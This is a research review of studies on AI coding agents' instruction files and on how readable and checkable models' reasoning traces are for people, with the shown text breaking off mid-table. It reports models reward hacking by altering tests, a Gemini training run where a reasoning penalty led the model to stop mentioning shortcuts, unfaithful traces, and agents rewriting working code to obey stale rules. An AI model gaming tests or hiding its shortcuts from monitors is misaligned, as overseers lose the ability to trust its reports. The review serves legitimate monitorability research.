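Files can grow even when nobody forgets anything, if people usually respond to a problem by adding a rule. In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 99 developers, and 78% said they changed rules to correct an AI's mistakes, typically by adding a prohibition and leaving the existing rules alone. If the supplier's agent charges a customer during a dispute, for example, somebody adds a line to the file, but no similar event prompts anyone to remove one.

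### Comments that record the reason

If lost reasons are the problem, developers could write them down, but most don't. Zarzycki estimated that 74% of instructions come without a reason. Chakrabarti put the share above 99%, but did so by searching for phrases such as "because" and "so that", which would miss reasons worded differently. Their findings are closer on how rarely developers record what went wrong, the reason that would help most in deciding what to delete. Chakrabarti found it in about 1.5% of instructions, and Zarzycki found that only 11% of projects cite an incident or other evidence anywhere in their files.

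Chakrabarti proposes attaching a comment to each rule. The next maintainer sees it, but software removes it before the agent reads the file:

```
- Never add a late fee to a disputed invoice.
  # March: the agent charged Baker during an open dispute.
  # Delete once the billing program checks for disputes.
```

To test the idea, Chakrabarti took writing tasks with conditions that a program can check, such as an exact number of sentences, and hid the conditions. One AI model wrote a response, following a list of rules that started empty. A program checked the response against two of the hidden conditions. A second AI model, the maintainer, then received a vague complaint, such as that the response had the wrong number of sentences, and could add or delete rules. The maintainer had no memory of earlier rounds, so its only record of them was the list and any comments.

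These are the results after 51 rounds on 184 tasks. Excess size compares the final list with the task's original instructions, which averaged 2.2 per task.

| Maintainer | Rules at the end | Excess size | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comments | 6.6 | 211.3% | 44.0% |
| Generic comments from a fixed pool | 5.3 | 147.9% | 42.6% |
| Comments with reasons | 2.2 | 1.4% | 44.0% |

The lists with reasons were a third as long and worked equally well. But a shorter run, of 15 rounds on 64 tasks, complicates the result. Excess sizes in that run are measured against the shortest list that still worked, which averaged 1.8 rules, so they can't be compared with those above.

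| Maintainer | Rules at the end | Excess size |
|---|---|---|
| No comments | 2.9 | 56.0% |
| Wrote comments but never saw them again | 2.4 | 35.9% |
| Saw comments from unrelated tasks | 1.8 | −0.2% |
| Saw its own comments | 2.0 | 12.7% |

Scrambled comments, taken from unrelated tasks, shortened the list at least as much as real comments did, so a short list is not evidence that the reasons helped. But the lists from the scrambled group met 5.1 percentage points fewer of the conditions, apparently because maintainers who saw irrelevant reasons deleted rules they needed. The 51-round run used generic comments from a fixed pool instead of scrambled ones, so it can't show what scrambled comments would do over a longer period.

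The successful comments followed a strict template that recorded the failure that prompted the rule, a guess about its cause, what would disprove the guess, and which guesses had already failed. When the maintainer wrote free prose instead, the lists ended up about as long as with no comments. Chakrabarti had tried several other formats before choosing this template. A developer who simply adds "because" to each rule may therefore gain little.

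The experiment has other limits. The tasks had two or three hidden conditions each, whereas real files have dozens of rules. The conditions never changed, and feedback arrived in every round. All the lists did badly compared with the original instructions, which met about 86% of the conditions. Chakrabarti ran the 51-round version only once. Every maintainer was an AI model, so the results don't show what people would do with such comments.

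More capable models accumulated more excess rules. In 15-round runs without comments, Claude Haiku 4.5 ended with 1.7 times as many rules as the original instructions, and the stronger Opus 5 ended with 6.7 times as many. Comments reduced the excess for both models, especially Opus 5. If this holds outside the experiment, better models will make instruction files longer unless someone changes how the models maintain those files.

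Chakrabarti also had a model prune 11 real instruction files. The model deleted 17% of the rules when it had comments that another model had reconstructed from the project's history, and 6% when it had none. Agents then followed 42.1% of the relevant instructions with the original files, 44.2% with the files pruned using comments, and 37.6% with the files pruned without them. Pruning with comments was therefore only slightly better than not pruning.

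### Accurate about folders, less accurate about rules

Even a short instruction file can be wrong. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) compares instruction files from 3,346 projects with the code they describe. It covers two kinds of statement, both of which appear in the supplier's file. A path claim names a folder or file, as in "The late-fee code is in billing/fees/". A dependency rule limits what one part of a program may use from another, as in "Code in billing/fees/ must not use code from billing/reports/".

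A program could not find 5.3% of the 41,090 paths. Ghimire and Damian checked a sample of the missing paths by hand and found that 42% were real mistakes, while the rest were things like made-up examples. That gives an error rate of about 2.2%, similar to the rate in the same projects' READMEs, the introductory files that developers write for people.

Dependency rules were much less reliable. Of the 184 that Ghimire and Damian could test, 33 (18%) were already broken when they were written. In 26 of these cases, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first instruction file. One file bans agents from using a data-handling library in business code, although that code already used it in 107 places. The true share of broken rules is probably higher, because a check of 40 rules that had passed found five with a violation the program had missed.

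Several of these rules describe a change in progress. For example, one project's instruction file banned a library for building web pages because the team was "actively removing" it, and the number of uses fell from 132 to 74. Most files give no such explanation, so a reader can't tell from "must not use" whether the code already follows the rule or the team hopes it eventually will.

A dependency rule also takes more work to check than a path, because the reader has to search all the code the rule covers instead of looking for one folder. Ghimire and Damian suggest another reason, which is that an agent fails visibly when it looks for a folder that isn't there. Developers had fixed 61% of the path claims that went out of date, mostly in the same commit that moved the code. The others had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the records ended.

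Wrong rules in instruction files matter because coding agents usually follow them. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. Two agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, followed the file in 90% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those.

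Xu and Wu mostly fixed this by adding one sentence that told the agents to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation. With that sentence, 91% of choices matched the code. But it would be a mistake to use it in the project that is removing its old library, because an agent would treat the 74 remaining uses as the convention to follow. The agent needs to distinguish lines that describe the code from lines that state goals, and Ghimire and Damian recommend that developers mark the difference.

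### What happened when one developer capped the main file

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, tried limiting the size of AGENTS.md, the instruction file in a personal project for job applications, language study and paperwork. Three AI agents edited the project daily, and over two weeks the file grew from 916 words to 3,543. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then added a check that rejected any commit that made the file too long. The file shrank to 1,927 words that day and to 1,435 by day 41.

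The rules had moved into other files, which the agents load only for particular tasks or folders. Across all the files, the rules grew from 4,921 words at the start to 17,366 on day 18, four days after the cap. On day 20 Hassanzadeh Aliabadi merged and cut them by hand, reducing the total to 11,877 words, but by day 41 it had risen to 15,122.

This arrangement may suit an agent, which loads less text at the start of each session. But a person checking the rules now has more to read, in more places, and must also look for conflicts between files. Leveson's group similarly found that hidden details made the collision-avoidance specification harder to understand.

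Larger projects often have several instruction files too, because different agents read different ones. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic in different files of one project, and 16% of the pairs gave different guidance. In Dawarich, a program that records where its user has been, AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md specify different tools for checking code formatting. Some differences are legitimate, since half of the pairs applied to different parts of a project. But the same topic often appears under different headings, so someone who updates one file may not notice that the other needs the same change.

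Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also tested whether old fixes were still necessary by replaying five past failures with and without the fix that had followed each one. The main agent, which ran on a newer model, completed four of the tasks. In three of them, it did not repeat the failure even without the fix. For instance, it no longer quoted a decision that a later log entry had reversed, even without the rule against it. Three runs per version are too few to show that a rule is safe to delete, but the 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so a developer could afford many more.

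The study covers six weeks of one person's project, and that person designed the rules, the cap and the tests. It shows that a cap on one file can fail to limit the total, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### What growth does and doesn't show about readers

The repository histories are good evidence that people add rules more often than they remove them, but weak evidence that people can't understand the files. The rule "Never add a late fee to a disputed invoice" is easy to understand, but it doesn't give a reason, so the maintainer may not know why it is there.

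Maintainers may also leave a rule in place because it works, because one extra line causes them no trouble, or because they haven't opened the file in months. In the projects that Ghimire and Damian studied, 38% of the files had never changed. Zarzycki found that developers had edited 82% of instruction sets, but those were in popular, active projects. An unedited file gives no evidence of whether its readers have forgotten anything.

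AI agents sometimes maintain these files. Zarzycki found an agent's signature on about a quarter of the commits that changed them, and agents don't always leave one. If an agent added a rule, perhaps no person ever knew the reason for it.

It is also unclear how much growth harms the agents. Chakrabarti writes that the files grow until agents "become non-functional", but in 1,018 titles for wholesale rewrites, developers never said that the file had stopped working, and they said that it was too long in only 5%. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) varied the length of a CLAUDE.md from 25 to 500 lines across 1,650 sessions. Length had no detectable effect on whether the agent followed one simple rule, to begin each function with a certain comment. It might matter more for rules that take more judgement. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) reports that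 instruction files raised costs without meaningfully improving agents' performance, although agents generally used the tools that the files recommended. Even if an agent follows a long file reliably, people may still be unable to check it.

None of these studies tested whether developers can find the errors in an instruction file. Ghimire and Damian's work came closest, as a by-product. To decide whether 51 rules had really been broken, Ghimire had to judge what each rule's author had meant. A second reviewer checked the verdicts against the code and accepted 49 of them, but the agreement may be inflated because the reviewer could see Ghimire's answers. Both also judged one rule at a time, after a program had already found the code that seemed to break it.

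## Measurements of how readable AI reasoning traces are

Researchers mostly use AI models to measure how readable other models' reasoning traces are, because people could never grade more than a sample. A typical instruction file has a few hundred words, and its maintainer can reread it. The reasoning trace for a single exam question can be several times as long, and the model writes a new one for every question.

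### How training produces a trace

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It first learns to do this from a huge amount of human text, so its early step-by-step reasoning looks much like a person's. Developers then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem several times, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the model more likely to write text like that in its successful attempts.

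For example, the problem might be to work out what a customer owes after a $100 invoice, two $25 late fees and a $10 discount. Here are two attempts:

```
Two late fees come to $50, which makes $150.
The discount takes off $10. Answer: $140.

Fees doubled, fees overshadow, net forty upward.
Answer: $140.
```

The program that gives the reward does not check the reasoning, so two attempts that reach the right answer earn the same reward, even if one is worded oddly and the other plainly. Training therefore reinforces the odd wording as much as the plain wording.

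A model that starts with plain English may still keep using it, because the reward neither encourages nor discourages it. Developers can also influence how traces are written, such as by penalizing length or giving the model examples of tidy reasoning to imitate. But they don't always disclose this, so it's hard to tell why one company's traces are clearer than another's.

### How long traces are

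Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 traces from 12 openly available models working on problems from mathematics competitions, graduate-level science and the American law school admission test. Average trace length ranged from 686 tokens for Google's Gemma-3-12B to 5,716 for Nvidia's OpenReasoning-32B.

The longer figure is about 4,300 words, at roughly three quarters of a word per token. Reading them takes about 14 minutes at 300 words a minute, and checking the mathematics would take longer. If the sentences average 20 words, the trace has about 215 sentences and about 23,000 pairs of sentences.

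The researchers cut off each response at 8,192 tokens, so some traces would have been longer. They also left out GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash because their developers give outsiders only summaries of the reasoning. The figures therefore describe open models that are well behind the best current ones. Outside auditors of leading commercial models often can't read the traces.

Long traces are a burden to read, and participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that they were repetitive and badly organised. But a short trace can be worse. Roytburg and colleagues point out that a trace consisting only of "the answer is 5" shows no reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

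### Long, strange or unfaithful

When a trace is long but its sentences are clear, the difficulty is finding the sentence that matters. A short trace can be worded so strangely that nobody can follow it. A trace can also be short and clear but unfaithful. For instance, if a user adds "I think the customer owes $140", the model may adopt that answer and then write out arithmetic that leads to it.

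Readers can see when a reasoning trace is long or strangely worded, but they usually can't tell from reading it whether it is unfaithful. Researchers have to detect that by experiment. For example, they might ask a model the same question with and without a hint from the user and, if the answer changes, check whether the trace mentions the hint.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares how important each step of a trace looks with how much it mattered to the answer. The text gave fairly good clues about which steps had mattered when the answer was wrong, but almost none when it was right. This makes the text more useful to an auditor looking for the cause of a known failure than to one who wants to understand why a model succeeded. But auditors often don't know in advance whether the answer is right, so they can't safely skip the steps that look unimportant.

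### The dispute over strange wording

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested 14 models. Three of them, DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, but then gave coherent final answers. Claude models were much more legible. Reasoning was less legible on harder questions, and larger models tended to be less legible than smaller ones trained in the same way.

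Jose also cut traces off once they became illegible, which reduced accuracy by 53%. This suggested that the models made some use of text that people couldn't read. But the cuts also removed any readable reasoning that would have followed, so the experiment doesn't show that the illegible text itself helped.

DeepSeek has published R1, so any company with enough hardware can run it and sell access. Jose's main R1 test sent all its requests to a host called Targon. Another researcher later reran the test with Jose's code through a different host, Novita. As before, R1 answered 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, without seeing the multiple-choice options, and OpenAI's GPT-4o rated how illegible each trace was.

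| | Original host | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 37% | 41% |
| Incorrect answers | 40% | 29% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. The 20% comes from the data Jose released. The paper gave 29%, and nobody has explained the difference. Whichever figure is right, the gibberish disappeared in the rerun, where no trace scored above 5.

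R1 gave more wrong answers on the host that produced more strange wording. This suggests that the host was at fault, because the answers should have been better there if strange wording were R1's normal and most effective way of thinking. On the questions with the least legible original traces, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% in the rerun on the second host. Selecting questions on which the first host did badly exaggerates that gap, but the second host also did better overall.

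Jose found the rerun convincing and agreed that faulty hosting had contaminated the results and that some of the paper's claims were unsupported. Jose also said that, according to others, GPT-4o had given bad scores to some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow.

The finding about R1 should therefore be set aside, and the claim about larger models is in doubt too. Smaller models trained to imitate R1 had scored about 3.3 in Jose's test. R1's score of 4.3 made it less legible than those models, but a score of 2.3 would make it more legible. The smaller models may also have had hosting problems, so this doesn't show that larger models are more legible.

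The results for QwQ may hold up. Jose thinks they depend less on the host but is not confident, and the rerun didn't include that model. R1-Zero is the strongest remaining case because DeepSeek also reported that its traces were hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first giving it examples of readable reasoning, and added such examples when it trained R1. Jose also still thinks models may benefit somewhat from reasoning that people can't read, which could be true even if they would do better with readable reasoning.

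### What OpenAI's o3 adds

The evidence of strange wording is better for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Its traces contained strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In its answers to science questions, the word "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. OpenAI runs the model itself, so nobody has suggested that an outside host caused this wording.

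Researchers disagree about whether o3 is typical. Some think that wording drifts whenever training rewards only correct answers, and that other companies' traces look normal because those companies trained their models to write that way. Anthropic has said that it applied such training to the reasoning of Claude models before version 4.5, and later models learned partly from the earlier models' traces. If those researchers are right, Claude's good scores in Jose's test are weak evidence of how readable traces would be without such training.

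Others think o3 is the exception. Models from Google, xAI, DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies reason in much more ordinary English, and some of them are more capable than o3 or have probably had more reinforcement learning. On this view, a model's starting point matters most. A model that begins with clear reasoning will mostly keep it, while one that picks up odd habits early may strengthen them and pass them on to any successor trained on its traces.

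A version of o3 from before its safety training mostly lacked the endless repetition, so rewarding correct answers probably didn't cause the worst of the gibberish. But that version already used words in peculiar ways, so safety training can't explain all of o3's strange language.

The first view is hard to refute if its supporters can attribute every readable trace to training the company kept secret. Researchers could test it by starting from several readable models, rewarding only correct answers, and publishing traces from every stage of training. The first view would be right if wording drifted in nearly all of the models, but the starting point would be the better explanation if it drifted in only a few.

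### Asking another model to rate the text

The most common way to measure legibility is to have another AI model grade it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale from 0 to 4, which Davies and Bearman want developers to report. Four models, including DeepSeek R1, scored above 99% of the maximum on difficult tasks. R1's score is much more consistent with the rerun than with Jose's original result.

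These grades have the same weakness as Flesch scores. They can identify gibberish, but they don't show whether someone could find a wrong step among 200 clear ones. In a few cases, the rating model detected that a trace contradicted part of the final answer. This rightly didn't affect the legibility grade, since a reader can follow a contradiction. An AI model also doesn't get tired after ten minutes of reading, so it may give a high grade to a trace that most people would abandon.

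Emmons and colleagues checked whether Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated its own reasoning too highly by repeating the ratings with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and got similar results. This is some evidence that the ratings are consistent, but the two models come from the same family and may miss the same problems. A rater from another company would have made the test stronger, and human raters would have been better still.

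### Counting repetition and changes of mind

Other measures cover particular features that make a trace tiresome to read, such as redundancy. Roytburg and colleagues had a program turn each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They counted a sentence as redundant if its similarity to any earlier sentence was above 0.85, where 1 means identical. In traces from DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking, 16% to 31% of sentences were redundant. To check the cut-off, the researchers used their own judgement to rank the models by how repetitive the traces seemed, and cut-offs between 0.7 and 0.85 agreed best with that ranking.

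*Backtracking* means abandoning one line of reasoning for another. The crudest way to count it is to search for words such as "Wait". Roytburg and colleagues instead asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to list the steps where a model changed course, then compared its counts with two people's counts on 60 traces.

The people and the AI model ranked the traces in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.72. They mostly agreed on whether a trace contained any backtracking but often disagreed on the exact number of times, partly because it is unclear what to count. If a model suggests four methods in a row, it may have backtracked four times, once or not at all. The measure is therefore good enough for comparing models but not for stating exactly how many times a model backtracked in a given trace.

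Neither count measures whether the text helps or hinders an auditor. A repeated calculation may be a useful check. A sentence that begins "Wait" may be where the model corrects a mistake, in which case deleting it would make the trace tidier but less informative.

### Whether a weaker model can continue the trace

Roytburg and colleagues designed a measure called *transfer utility* to penalise missing steps. They gave a weaker model a problem and the opening part of a stronger model's trace, and asked it to finish. They repeated this with longer and longer openings, and averaged the weaker model's accuracy over all of them.

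In a simplified example with invented figures, the weaker model solves 20% of the problems after reading a quarter of each of one model's traces, 40% after half, 70% after three quarters and 90% after the whole trace, for an average of 55%. With another model's traces, it solves 20%, 20%, 30% and 90% at the same points, for an average of 40%. Both sets of traces eventually lead to the answer, but the second set leaves out steps that the weaker model needed.

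This table shows five of the 12 models. A rank of 1 means the shortest traces, the least redundancy or the highest transfer utility.

| Model | Accuracy | Shortness | Redundancy | Transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 3 | 7 |

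OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model and had the least redundant traces, but its traces had almost the lowest transfer utility, meaning they were among the hardest for weaker models to continue. The researchers' conclusion that the best-performing models rank lowest on transfer utility is too strong, because Kimi and DeepSeek-R1 were among the four most accurate models and ranked first and third on that measure. Across all 12 models, the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was only −0.39.

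Longer traces tended to be easier to continue, so the measure conflicts with brevity. A long trace might help merely by stating the answer early, but the models ranked in a similar order when the researchers used only the text before the answer first appeared.

They also ran a test similar to looking for planted errors. A larger model inserted a wrong answer into the middle of a trace and edited the trace slightly so that the conclusion followed from it. A weaker model then judged whether the trace was correct. On mathematics problems, it raised far fewer false alarms and missed somewhat fewer errors when traces had high transfer utility. On graduate science questions, the advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. A weak model can redo a sum, but extra steps won't help it catch a misstated chemistry fact if it doesn't know the correct one. The same presumably applies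 to people.

Planted errors were sometimes easier to catch than natural ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the weaker model scored 0.83 on errors planted in GPT-OSS-120B's mathematics traces, but only 0.47 on mistakes GPT-OSS-120B had made itself. The drop was much smaller for DeepSeek-R1, from 0.90 to 0.85. The natural mistakes came from harder problems, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a good score on planted errors can overstate how well someone would catch natural ones.

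The researchers did not test transfer utility on people. A small AI model can fail because it is bad at arithmetic, and it can succeed by picking up patterns that a person would miss. It might also solve an easy problem without using the trace. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar test that avoids this last difficulty by showing the reader only the unfinished trace and not the problem. Models also try to finish their own traces. If a model could finish its own traces but other models could not, that would suggest it had developed a private shorthand.

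### Training only for correct answers

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B in different ways. They rewarded one copy only for correct answers. For another, they cut its traces off at three points, had three other models finish them, and rewarded the copy when those models reached the same answer it had, whether or not that answer was right.

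A separate AI model then rated the traces, using the same prompt as Emmons and colleagues. The scores below are averages over four sets of reasoning problems.

| Training | Legibility score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 93.2 |
| Correct answers only | 91.1 |
| Traces that others can finish | 94.7 |

The copy trained only for correct answers had the lowest score on all four sets, as we would expect if nothing in its training protected readability. But the effect is small. The scores are a 0-to-4 grade stretched to 100, so a drop of 2.1 points is about a twelfth of a grade, which could mean that one trace in 12 fell by a single grade. The researchers trained on only 1,250 problems, and much longer training might or might not do more damage. People did not check these ratings either.

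Faithfulness also fell slightly. On a set of murder mysteries, for example, the original model credited the user's hint in 76% of cases where the hint had changed its answer. After training only for correct answers, it did so in 73%.

Training Qwen3-14B to write traces that other models could finish improved legibility and faithfulness, but reduced its accuracy by about three percentage points. Adding this reward to the reward for correct answers worked badly because the two seemed to cancel out. The researchers had more success when they first trained the reasoning to be easy to follow, and then trained the answers without directly training the reasoning text. The resulting model was more accurate than the original, and its traces were slightly more legible. Rewarding traces that other readers can follow can therefore provide some of the incentive for legibility that a reward for correct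 answers lacks, at least when the readers are AI models.

### When Google penalised the reasoning by accident

Developers could try to improve traces by penalising bad reasoning directly, but an accident at Google shows how this can go wrong. Models in training sometimes take shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task. For instance, a coding agent meant to repair the supplier's billing program might change the tests so that the faulty program passes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning.

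Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the traces, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The model failed to mention 11.2% of the shortcuts it took at the start of training and 36.4% by the end.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 1,260 at the end for every 1,000 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 112 to about 459, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. The 61% fall in shortcut-related words would then mostly reflect briefer or vaguer mentions, and anyone who judged the run by searching for those words would have thought the problem was shrinking.

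This was a small run and not part of any model that Google released. In a similar Google run where the penalty was not based on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty in the first run therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning them. The legibility ratings might not have reflected this change, because a trace that omits a shortcut can be as easy to read as one that mentions it.

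## Experiments with people reading AI reasoning traces

A legibility score from an AI model doesn't show what a person understands from a reasoning trace. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a trace influenced later ones.

### Guessing which sentence influenced the model

To test whether one sentence influenced a later one, the researchers deleted only the earlier sentence and had the model write the later one again. They turned off the randomness in the model's output, so any change had to come from the deletion. If the new sentence had a clearly different meaning, the model had depended on the deleted one.

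In one example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out how many metres that makes. Its trace begins roughly like this:

```
[A] Let's see, James is doing sprints.
[B] He does 3 sprints of 60 m, 3 times a week.
    I need the weekly total.
[C] I'll take this one step at a time.
[D] First I should understand the parts.
    That's 3 sprints a session and 3 sessions.
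```

Target: Each sprint is 60 metres.
```

Participants had to choose the lettered sentence whose removal would change the target. As a hint, they saw the start of the replacement, which was about what to find first. The correct answer is C, though B seems the obvious choice because it is the only candidate that gives the length of a sprint. The question also contains "60 m", which is probably why deleting B made no difference. Deleting one of two duplicate rules from an instruction file can mislead a maintainer in the same way.

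Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 of these questions. On average they got 29% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and nobody reached 50%. They spent an average of 52 seconds on each question, but taking longer didn't help. They scored 38% on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 21% on traces from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. A score below chance suggests that something in Qwen's text drew people towards the wrong sentences.

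Asking a group did not solve the problem. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer. These popular answers were right 40% of the time, according to the paper's main text. The abstract gives 42%, which must be an error because it would require ten and a half right answers out of 25.

Someone who chooses B has understood the argument, since B does support the claim that each sprint is 60 metres. Their only mistake is about what caused the model to write that claim at that point. An auditor can check whether the weekly total is right without knowing the cause. The cause matters more to an auditor who wants to know why an agent deleted a test from the supplier's billing program, because the reason that seems most natural to a reader may have had no influence on the deletion.

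The experiment also judges a sentence's influence only by whether removing it changes the next sentence. Removing C did, but the model might have mentioned the 60 metres one sentence later and reached the same total. The low scores therefore show that people are bad at predicting a model's next sentence after a deletion, but they are weaker evidence that people misunderstand how the model reached its answer.

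### Raw traces, summaries and explanations

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked people to rate how easy four kinds of reasoning trace were to follow. The traces were for questions about which events overlapped in time, and each question came with a text containing the relevant facts. DeepSeek-R1 produced the raw traces. Another AI model wrote summaries of them in under 100 words, as well as longer explanations. An ordinary program produced the fourth kind by picking out the relevant facts. Each participant saw five examples of one kind of trace, and 25 people rated each kind.

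| Rating | Raw trace | Summary | Explanation | Program's trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| The task was mentally demanding | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

Raw traces did worst on every question. The second row is the most interesting for an auditor, because people thought summaries had fewer gaps than raw traces, even though a summary leaves out most of the steps. People reading a summary didn't have the original trace, so they could judge only whether the summary seemed complete. Bhambri and colleagues did not ask anyone to find an error.

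A less drastic way to help readers is to keep the whole trace but organise it. In Felder, Miller and colleagues' *RETRACE* (2025), an AI model divides a trace into phases, such as a first solution and later checks, and summarises each phase. Readers can click on a summary to open the original text. The two layouts show the phases either as blocks that fill the screen or along a timeline, where longer phases take up more space.

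Eighteen people used both layouts and plain text, with a different problem each time. In the table, the rating rows show medians and the other rows show the number of people.

| | Blocks | Timeline | Plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of participant's account of the model's strategy (0–2) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Found where the model became confident | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Ease of the task (1–7) | 5 | 6 | 4 |
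| Workload (lower is better) | 12.5 | 15 | 20.5 |
| Judged the final answer correctly | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 17 of 18 |

People found the task significantly easier with the timeline than with plain text, which one participant compared to "a book without chapters". The blocks significantly reduced their workload. The layouts did not significantly reduce the time people took, perhaps because they had to click through them.

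With either layout, participants were also much better at estimating how much of a trace the model had spent checking its work. Their median error was 0.3 percentage points, compared with 14.6 with plain text, but both layouts displayed the answer. The layouts did not help people judge whether the model was right, but there was little room for improvement because 17 out of 18 managed it with plain text, and one problem only required adding 48 to half of 48. As with the diagrams of SQL queries, the evidence that visible structure helps people see what a text does is stronger than the evidence that it helps them catch errors.

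### Searching short traces for mistakes

In Huang, Tan and colleagues' *TRUST* (2025), 15 doctoral students in computer science checked AI reasoning about ten school-level maths problems. Without AI help, they scored an F1 of 0.77.

F1 combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of the reader's flags that are right, and *recall* is the share of the errors that the reader flags:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)
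```

Suppose a set of traces contains 13 faulty steps, and a reader flags 13 steps, ten of which are faulty. Precision and recall are both 77%, so F1 is 0.77. In another set with ten faulty steps, a reader flags all ten but also six sound ones. Precision is 62.5% and recall is 100%, which again gives an F1 of 0.77. The scores are the same even though the first reader missed three errors and the second only wasted some time on sound steps.

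The F1 score also depends on whether a hit means catching a faulty step or approving a sound one. Huang and colleagues say that typically 70% to 85% of the steps in AI reasoning are correct. If 75% are correct and a hit means approving a sound step, someone who approves everything without reading it gets an F1 of 0.86. We can therefore learn little from a single score of 0.77 about how many errors the students missed. A system that divided the traces among people, AI models and ordinary programs scored 0.89, but ten problems are too few to show how well this would work elsewhere.

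In a larger experiment, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues had 125 people each check ten solutions to school maths problems (*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, 2025). Participants had to decide whether a solution was correct and, if it wasn't, find the wrong step. The detection rate was 73.5% for people who read plain text and 85.6% for people who saw the same reasoning as a graph, with colours linking each number to the problem. The graph also reduced the average time per solution from 65 seconds to 58.

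People failed about a quarter of the time even when the text was plain and only four to seven steps long. Zhou and colleagues left out longer solutions partly because they might overburden participants. At roughly 12 seconds a step, a trace with 215 steps would take about 42 minutes to check. It could take longer if later steps are harder, since they may depend on more of the earlier text. The researchers drew on a pool of 450 faulty solutions and 50 correct ones, so participants who expected to find a mistake would usually have been right, whereas an auditor may read hundreds of sound steps before reaching a bad one.

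More structure can make reasoning harder to check. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats for GPT-5's reasoning, including plain steps, a plan followed by its execution, and a list of smaller problems. The 50 participants preferred the plans and the smaller problems, but were better at finding planted errors in the plain steps. They also raised more false alarms with the formats they preferred, and trusted those formats without being very willing to check them.

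The two studies changed different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the success of the graph. Zhou and colleagues displayed the same reasoning in different ways. Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 write new reasoning for each format, so a plan gave people additional text to read and check. The traces in their study averaged fewer than four steps, too short for a plan to save much work. A plan might be more useful in a trace with 200 steps, but the experiment didn't test that. It does show that people's preferences are a poor basis for choosing a format for auditing.

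### Summary or original

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether summaries of a model's reasoning help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Such summaries are usually all that outsiders see of a leading model's reasoning. The problems came from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Participants had finished high school, and the problems were too hard for most of them to solve. Each participant judged eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

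There were 25 people in each group. The third column follows from the precision and recall that Palod and colleagues report.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
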